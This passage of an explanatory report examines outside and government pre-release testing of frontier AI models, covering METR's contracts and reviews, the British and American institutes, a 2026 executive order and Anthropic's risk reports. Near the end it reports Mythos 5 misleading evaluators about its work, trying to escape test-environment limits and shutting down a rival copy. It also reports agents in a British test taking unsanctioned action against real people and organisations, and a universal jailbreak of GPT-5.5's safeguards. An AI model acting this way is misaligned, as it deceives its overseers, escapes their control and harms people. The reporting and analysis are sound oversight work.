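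Another excerpt relaxes the rule for noncommercial research on versions that OpenAI has made generally available, but expressly excludes results from versions it has withheld. OpenAI normally withholds models without safeguards, such as the railfree GPT-5.6 Sol. Under such a term, testers are least free to publish findings from their most informative access. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative, so METR's own contract may differ.

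OpenAI and METR also describe the purpose of the review differently. OpenAI wrote that it checks publications for "confidentiality and factual accuracy", whereas METR understood the check to cover confidentiality and intellectual property. Including accuracy gives a company much wider grounds to object. It could sincerely believe that a finding it disliked was inaccurate, and under the published terms the company would decide.

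Going by METR's account, OpenAI has not abused this power. But even an unused veto can have an effect, because a tester who expects an objection may write more cautiously from the start. Outsiders would not see this in the final text, and the tester might not notice it either.

### The terms for Claude Opus 5.5

Three months later, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 for Anthropic on different terms. Under an unpaid agreement, METR drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card on the day of release (METR, 2026).

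Anthropic thus had more direct influence over the wording than OpenAI did, but the text could not be attributed to METR without METR's agreement. This protects METR from having to endorse a conclusion it does not hold. It helps the public less, because METR did not explain what would have happened if it had failed to agree with Anthropic.

METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It had access to the model through an interface for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

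METR found that Claude Opus 5.5 made moderate gains over the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, with no sudden jump, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*. On long tasks, the model still showed weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided. METR thought it unlikely that Opus 5.5 could fully automate AI research and development.

METR called this evaluation preliminary. It did not check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies or assess the model's alignment (whether the model's behaviour and aims match what its developer intends). In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, by contrast, METR had given its opinion on a named threshold in OpenAI's framework.

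These limits are easy to miss in the developer's own documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers and that the company's measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That statement is accurate but limited, and a hurried reader could take it to mean that outsiders had approved Anthropic's decision under its safety policy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions near the top that METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model before release, but a reader who stops there learns only that a test took place.

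Testers also don't always get the version that customers will use. For its company-wide assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, METR received an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. That version was stronger at AI research than the released one, which made the test stricter. The version of GPT-4 tested in 2023 was weaker than the released one, which made that test less strict.

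### The developers' case for outside tests

Developers defend these arrangements as a supplement to their own work. OpenAI argues that outside assessors bring different methods and guard against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one expects. It offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and no payment depends on the result. Some decline, including METR.

OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its tests rather than run their own. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user trained it further on biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it internally and had outside assessors review the method over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response to their comments, recorded which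 recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

This review was better for accountability than a test in one respect, because anyone could see what the assessors had asked for and why OpenAI had refused some of it. A tester's report can go into a system card without any reply. However, the assessors depended on OpenAI's account of its own experiment.

In a third kind of work, specialists test a model on problems from their own field. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had a panel devise biological scenarios and put them to a version of the model that answers any request. The panel scored how much the model would help an expert and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI included the results in its assessment before each release.

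The Frontier Model Forum takes a similar position on behalf of the industry. Its members hold that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a developer's internal processes. Like NTIA and GovAI, they cite insiders' better knowledge and the shortage of qualified outsiders. They add that, without technical standards, different assessors' results are hard to compare. The forum distinguishes assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods, naming METR as an example, from those that check the developer's work or supply expertise the developer lacks.

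The forum is right that outsiders cannot replace internal testing. OpenAI's monitoring of how its staff used GPT-5.6 Sol from day to day produced some of the most useful evidence about the model, and METR could not have done that monitoring. But the need for internal testing doesn't settle who should decide what happens after the tests. A contract could keep all the internal tests and still require the developer to publish a reply to the outsider's findings before launch, as OpenAI did voluntarily for gpt-oss.

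Two of the forum's other recommendations would keep outsiders dependent on the developer. It suggests that a limited check may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that a fuller independent evaluation may be more useful for one close to it. In practice the developer uses its own tests to judge how close a model is, so a developer that underestimates its model will also arrange too little outside scrutiny. The forum also recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests this is too restrictive, because METR's hardest questions were about what happened inside the company.

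### Tests and release decisions

In its 2025 account, OpenAI promises to explain how outside assessments "have shaped deployment decisions". Its clearest example, from the gpt-oss experiment, is a change in how OpenAI measured a risk. OpenAI mentions no release that an outside finding delayed or stopped, though a company making the case for outside testing would have had good reason to mention one.

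METR's published reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI no reason to hold those models back, and METR's findings on Claude Opus 5.5 gave Anthropic none either. So nobody has yet seen how either company would respond to a bad result from METR. The results so far are consistent with the models being safe enough, but also with the tests being too short or too weak to find a problem.

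The closest example of a published test changing a release came from a government. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that OpenAI said it had fixed them, but that the institute could not verify the final version. The fix is not known to have delayed the release.

Testing may have effects that the public never sees. A developer could postpone a launch by a month after a worrying interim report without saying why, and a confidentiality agreement of the kind OpenAI published would stop the tester from disclosing the reason. But a long delay is unlikely because testing happens so late. OpenAI received METR's interim report on GPT-5 only six days before METR published the final one, and METR had two working weeks with Opus 5.5. By that stage a company has usually prepared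 its launch, and a tester with an inconclusive result has little time to look further.

Delaying a release might not do much to reduce the dangers METR studies. METR pointed out that automated AI research and a model's escape from control could both happen before release, while the developer was using the model internally. It therefore tried to estimate the risk from the next six months of development. If it had found that risk to be high, the sensible response would have been to restrict the model's use inside OpenAI or to stop building on it.

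## Testing by governments before release: the American and British institutes

A private tester such as METR can examine an unreleased model only because the developer gives it access. The United States and Britain have had their own testing bodies since 2023, and these have also relied on voluntary agreements. In June 2026 the American government went beyond the agreements and twice restricted who could use a new model.

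### Two institutes and their agreements

Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023, also as the AI Safety Institute, and that the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of leaving behind regulation "used under the guise of national security". CAISI's main work hardly changed, and it still tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical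 weapons.

The American institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The British institute also made voluntary agreements with developers, and signed a memorandum with the American institute so that they could test together. In late 2024 the two jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

### How the British institute runs a test

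The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's methods in its first years. The institute tested whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, act without human control, or affect people, for example by manipulating them. It also tested the strength of each model's safeguards. It compared each model either with humans or with the best existing models.

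Because developers leave little time before a launch, the institute planned three levels of effort. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are surprising, staff spend another week or two attacking the model by hand and adapting the tests to it. A large jump in ability calls for several weeks of work by outside experts, sometimes including a study of how much better people do a task with the model than without it. By these estimates, METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 were enough for only one of the two lighter levels.

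The institute also writes down its methods, comparisons, scoring rules and a draft of the report before it receives the model. This partly fixes the criteria in advance. But the institute had not yet decided which scores would count as too dangerous, and called doing so a longer-term ambition. It also thought the science was too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe.

It wanted the developer to provide a version of the model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse, along with the ability to switch off other safeguards and train the model further. It also wanted the developer's own results and a guarantee that the developer would not log the test questions. An agreement might not provide all of this.

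### What the British tests found in 2026

The British institute's most striking published results are on hacking. It tests models with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker must chain many steps together.

In April 2026 the British AI Security Institute reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had at first offered only to selected partners. According to its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a person about 20 hours.

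Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts. A true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% would fit that result, so the test showed that the model could do this but not how reliably. The network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

| Model | Simulated network | Result |
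|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 22 of 32 steps on average; finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | solved every run it completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | solved 12 of 12 attempts |

The AI Security Institute built Zero Energy as a harder test. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network whose design had passed a security review, with no deliberately planted way in. Its builders spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched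 off, so the results show what the models can do, not what a customer could get from them.

It has also underestimated how fast models' cyber abilities are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut that to 4.7 months, The Decoder reported. Those rates amount to nearly threefold and nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

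The institute's work on safeguards bears more directly on release decisions. Its researchers took six hours to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards with a "universal jailbreak" that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried from OpenAI's list. According to The Decoder, a configuration problem later kept them from checking OpenAI's repairs. A tester with authority over the release could have insisted on solving that problem before release.

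The report on Zero Energy came out on 1 December 2026, when both Astra models already had public versions. It was more useful to defenders than to anyone deciding on a release. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to take old systems offline and treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. METR has no such agency to pass its findings to.

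### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none. Experts from across the government can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

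The announcement did not name the models or give any results. NIST referred to "voluntary product improvements" and mentioned no finding that would require a company to delay a release. But CAISI has said that its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026). People outside CAISI and the companies cannot judge how serious those vulnerabilities were.

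A company could also decline to take part. In June, Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* cited a New York Times report that Meta was the only large American developer not participating, and that officials were urging it to join.

### The order of 2 June

Four weeks after the CAISI announcement, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials on choosing those partners.

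In the text of the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than public release. Several summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, describe them as coming before public release. The 30 days are a maximum, and the government had considered 90, according to Mondaq. A model that went through all three of the British institute's levels in turn could easily need more than 30 days.

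The order covers only cyber capabilities and puts the NSA in charge of the threshold, while NIST, CAISI's parent, has a consulting role. CAISI had done the testing until then, but it does not decide which models the government should see.

Trump's order expressly bars any interpretation that would require new models to be licensed or cleared. The White House wrote on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, which it said would be "government overreach". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the machinery it created, and Mondaq's analysis warned that a company that declined to take part could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

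The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

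The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA for both setting the standard and judging models by it, which leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. These centres already work for the agencies involved and take no money from developers. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The agencies would still make the final decision.

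There is a decent case for keeping the test itself secret, since publishing it could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But that doesn't explain why the framework around the test, or the conditions for becoming a trusted partner, should be secret.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power unrelated to the institutes. On 12 June it directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. In response, the company switched both models off for everybody. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

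Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards and had been publicly released. The government acted because a trusted partner had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. Anthropic called the jailbreak simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. It also said the government had given it no detailed written support for the government's position.

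The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for releasing future models, according to a letter from Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

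OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 in the same weeks. According to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and at their request it opened the models on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. About 20 partners got access, according to Constantin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026). OpenAI sent the government a list and got feedback on it, but the criteria were unclear, according to a Wired report cited in The Indian Express article *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*.

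CAISI then tested the models further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Sam Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took part in the approval. According to Quartz (2026), he described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them. On 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, OpenAI released the models to the public with the administration's permission.

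The legal basis for the delay is hard to find. Constantin describes the partners as approved under the June order, but the framework that the order called for was not ready until August, and the order disclaims any power to require clearance. Quartz is probably right that the restriction went beyond the order. OpenAI treated it as a request and wrote that complying was the "strongest path to broader availability". The government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, which must have made the request hard to refuse.

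Of the arrangements so far, this comes closest to Bovens's idea of accountability. OpenAI had to explain itself to officials who could question it and delay the release. METR, which published its own inconclusive measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol on the day the preview began, could do neither. But the rules were not fixed beforehand, and no public document records what worried the officials, what OpenAI changed, or what result would have kept the model off the market. OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the tools from ordinary users and people defending computer systems.

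### Britain's access

The British institute has no comparable power, since no major developer is based in Britain. Jones (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without giving it to the institute. The institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

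The reason may have been American policy more than Anthropic's reluctance. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report, based on two anonymous sources, that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until the American government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had held back a second model by 25 September.

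On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after weeks of talks with the American government and the developers. He did not promise that this would last, saying that a country that relies on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The December report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that OpenAI was cooperating again, with safeguards removed. But a foreign government's request seems to have been enough to stop the testing for at least part of September.

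### What a state tester has and lacks

Governments can use secret information about weapons, and about the people who want them, when testing models. To judge whether a model would help somebody make a pathogen, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and states guard that knowledge closely. The British institute considers this access an advantage that only state-backed evaluators have. CAISI's agreements allow for the use of such information by providing for classified testing.

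Public money also frees the institutes from pleasing a client, though METR, which refuses payment, has much the same freedom. But governments have other interests in the companies. In July 2026 Altman confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government shareholding with the Trump administration. If the government took a stake, it would be examining a company it partly owned. With Anthropic, the worry is that the government might be biased against the company. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the two were in court when CAISI announced its new agreements.

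One strength of the British institute is that it has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, so it can compare new models directly with earlier ones. CAISI's position is less secure. In May 2026 it still had no permanent basis in law, although some members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one. Its director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher whom officials pushed out after four days, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic.

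Testing has its own dangers. On 28 July 2026, the British institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber test. Some of the agents under test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute, which disclosed the incident itself, had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters because testing what a model can do requires such conditions.

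Neither institute can block a release or make a developer hand over a model. The published terms include no duty to publish results. The British institute often publishes anyway, including results that embarrass a developer, as with GPT-5.5. CAISI's announcement gave a total of more than 40 evaluations but no findings. The American government did hold back two companies' models in June, but it acted through cabinet members and the Commerce Department's export powers, while CAISI supplied evidence.

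### A licence by stealth, or a courtesy

Industry critics see these tests turning into a licensing system that Congress never enacted. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned in May that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Carvao points to China, where providers of public-facing generative AI must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities before release, and where the system mixes safety with political control. He does not equate the American system with China's, but he thinks a safety review without legal limits could drift into licensing. This largely happened in June, when OpenAI waited for a permission that no statute required and Anthropic accepted conditions on its future models to get its current ones back.

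The opposite complaint is that the tests are voluntary and governments cannot enforce them. Developers can decline, as Meta did, or exclude a government, as Anthropic excluded Britain. A tester can find a serious flaw and be unable to check the fix before the model is released. Carvao thinks purely voluntary oversight will become harder to defend as AI systems spread through health, education and finance. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

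The two complaints are compatible. The agreements are not binding, and the binding powers were not written for testing AI models, so a developer can ignore one finding and lose its customers over another a month later. The outcome depends on how alarmed officials are and how well they get on with the company. Export controls are a particularly poor substitute for a rule on releases, because they depend on who is a foreigner, but the question in June was whether the safeguards worked.

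Carvao wants Congress to define a narrow class of models that must be tested and the risks to test for, set a deadline for the review, protect trade secrets and require some public reporting. He also objects that the current arrangements include no right of appeal. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wanted reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks", and the 13 days for GPT-5.6 would fit that range. Under such a law, OpenAI would have known on 26 June how long the wait could last, and Anthropic could have demanded the government's evidence in writing and contested it.

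## Written risk reports with outside review: Anthropic and METR

Since October 2025, Anthropic has explained in risk reports why it thinks its models are safe enough. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that its models pose a stated level of risk. METR reads the report with few or no redactions, usually asks for internal material as well, and then publishes a judgement on the argument.

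A written risk report with outside review requires more of a developer than a test does, because Anthropic has to write out the steps between its evidence and its conclusion, and a reviewer can point out any step that fails.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, commits it to a risk report every three to six months. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released by a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models used only inside the company if Anthropic judges that they pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports.

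Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, approve the risk report. They then send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the directors and are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

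A report must have an outside review if it covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusion. A highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or one that comes with a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic defines that acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research. Gains multiply, so if more computing power and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain a year, the combined yearly gain is 9, and at double the rate it is 9 × 9 = 81. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, discussing an earlier version of the policy, called the standard for "highly capable" a very high bar.

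Anthropic alone decides whether a model has reached that bar. Management has less control over the redaction test, because the board or the Trust, as well as the two executives, can declare a report significantly redacted. At least 200 employees also see the full text and can object that the public version omits too much.

The Trust has a separate power to request an outside review of all or part of any risk report. Anthropic must then arrange the review, though it may stay private. This power is the only route to a compulsory review that doesn't depend on Anthropic's own opinion of its model. Anthropic (2026) added it on 29 April 2026, along with the Trust's right to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not used the power by the time of the August 2026 report. The trustees learn about the models from Anthropic's briefings,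 much as OpenAI's directors depended on Altman for information.

Reviewers must have experience with dangerous-capability tests, including how such tests can give misleading results, and their income and reputation must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The people doing the review, and everyone above them in their organisation, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

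Outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The comments cover whether the report contains enough information, how sound its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, what would reduce the risk, and whether the redactions are fair. These rules do not require Anthropic to reply to a critical review or to delay anything because of one.

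### The pilot of October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that Anthropic expected to face later. It covered Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released on 22 May and 5 August 2025. The report addressed the risk of sabotage by the models themselves, such as hiding a weakness in Anthropic's code or corrupting the data used to train their successors.

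The argument covered nine such pathways and relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the draft report on 20 August, along with a critique by one of Anthropic's internal teams and sample data from its alignment tests. METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5. Among other things, it asked Anthropic to confirm that training had not quietly reduced relevant abilities and that the model had never been caught deliberately underperforming. It also asked that Anthropic's employees be able to read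 the company's answers.

One of those answers concerned whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, for example by penalising the model for writing about deception, which could have taught it to hide its intentions. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of its report.

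METR's earlier draft listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Of the three significant issues, METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims "instinctually", without reasoning about them in words that a monitor could catch. METR also thought the model might recognise alignment tests as tests more often than Anthropic allowed for. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, which would depend on its own precautions.

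METR still agreed that the risk was low. It also found the redactions reasonable and checked that Anthropic had marked each of them in the text, which gives readers some assurance that nothing else is missing. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4, but it did not publish the figure.

### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

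Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published a sabotage report on it five days later. Its policy at the time required such a report only for models that had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic had determined that Opus 4.6 had not. But it acknowledged that ruling out a crossing had become difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". With the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had therefore promised a report on every clearly more capable successor.

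METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 12 March. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's text, from 11 February and 3 March, published a separate review of each, and recommended that people read the first. Publishing both is good practice, because with only the review of the corrected text, the report would look as if it had been sound from the start.

METR again doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. The assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour that METR knew about, which suggested it might have missed more of the same kind. The model's awareness of being tested might also have weakened the results. METR thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without further analysis.

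METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist on 5 February, so METR's March verdict is not quite the one it would have given before the release.

### The May 2026 review

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and introduced regular risk reports. METR reviewed one section of the first report, which covered the risk that a model could automate research and development. The worry is that a model able to do the work of a top research team in weapons development, energy or AI could upset the balance of power between countries faster than anyone could respond. Anthropic argued that the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or from any less capable model it had made, was very low.

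METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR objected most to Anthropic's survey of its own staff about the model. It thought the survey had asked too few people and that the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

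Anthropic had also miscounted. One person had left a question unanswered, and the summary of the results treated the blank as a "no".

Some made-up numbers show why a single blank can matter in a small survey. Suppose 20 people answer a question about whether the model could do a researcher's job, and all of them say no. The largest share of "yes" opinions among similar staff that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is the *p* for which

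$(1-p)^{20}=0.05$

which gives about 14%. If one of the 20 had really left the question blank, and would have said yes, the limit rises to about 22%. The percentages may not be the main thing, either. One dissenter who works closely with the model may know something that the other 19 don't, and whoever reads "20 out of 20" will not go looking for that person.

METR also criticized Anthropic's argument for focusing on whether a model could fully automate research. A model might greatly speed up AI research well before it could replace the researchers, and that could be dangerous too. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

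METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because more evidence had come in since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so.

So Anthropic reached the right conclusion without showing that it was right. This did no known harm with Opus 4.6, but Anthropic has to make the same kind of argument for each stronger model. Staff who can't judge how much a model helps them might well give similar answers about a dangerous model, and the survey would then support the same conclusion even though it was false.

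Anthropic also lacked the better evidence when it released the model in February, because the facts that persuaded METR accumulated over the following three months. Anthropic may have had other good grounds that it left out of the report, but readers could not use those to check its decision.

The absence of public reports is fairly good evidence that no customer had automated a whole field of research, since somebody would probably have said so publicly. It is weak evidence about research inside Anthropic, because the public would not necessarily hear if the model were greatly speeding up that work.

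A defender could reply that the process worked. METR judged the quality of the argument separately from the truth of the conclusion, as Anthropic asks reviewers to do in its policy, and published both opinions. If METR had been asked only whether it agreed with the conclusion, it would have said yes, and the public would not have learned of the miscounted answer. Anthropic also planned to correct its report. METR reviewed the planned changes in a second document and promised another if the published text differed significantly.

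### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026 and raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese trade article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (ITmedia). The report's coverage date was 15 July, 30 days before publication, as the policy allows. The report dealt mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an unreleased model that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall.

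ITmedia reported that Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its own work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. In an experiment where several copies of Claude competed for resources, it shut down a rival. These were controlled tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, so they do not measure how often customers would see it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes, a point METR had pressed in October 2025 and again in March. The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but that review isn't an outside opinion.

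METR reviewed the section on misalignment first. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that the review questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

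The terms allowed Anthropic to veto the publication and redact any part of it, whereas the policy promises reviewers freedom to publish anything that is not confidential. Anthropic did not use these powers. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after its comments, none to the conclusions, and expected different terms in future.

METR had far more information for the section on automated research, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether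 METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this danger, that AI could speed up research substantially without replacing the researchers. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review did. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she concluded from METR's accompanying report on the speed of research at Anthropic that the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

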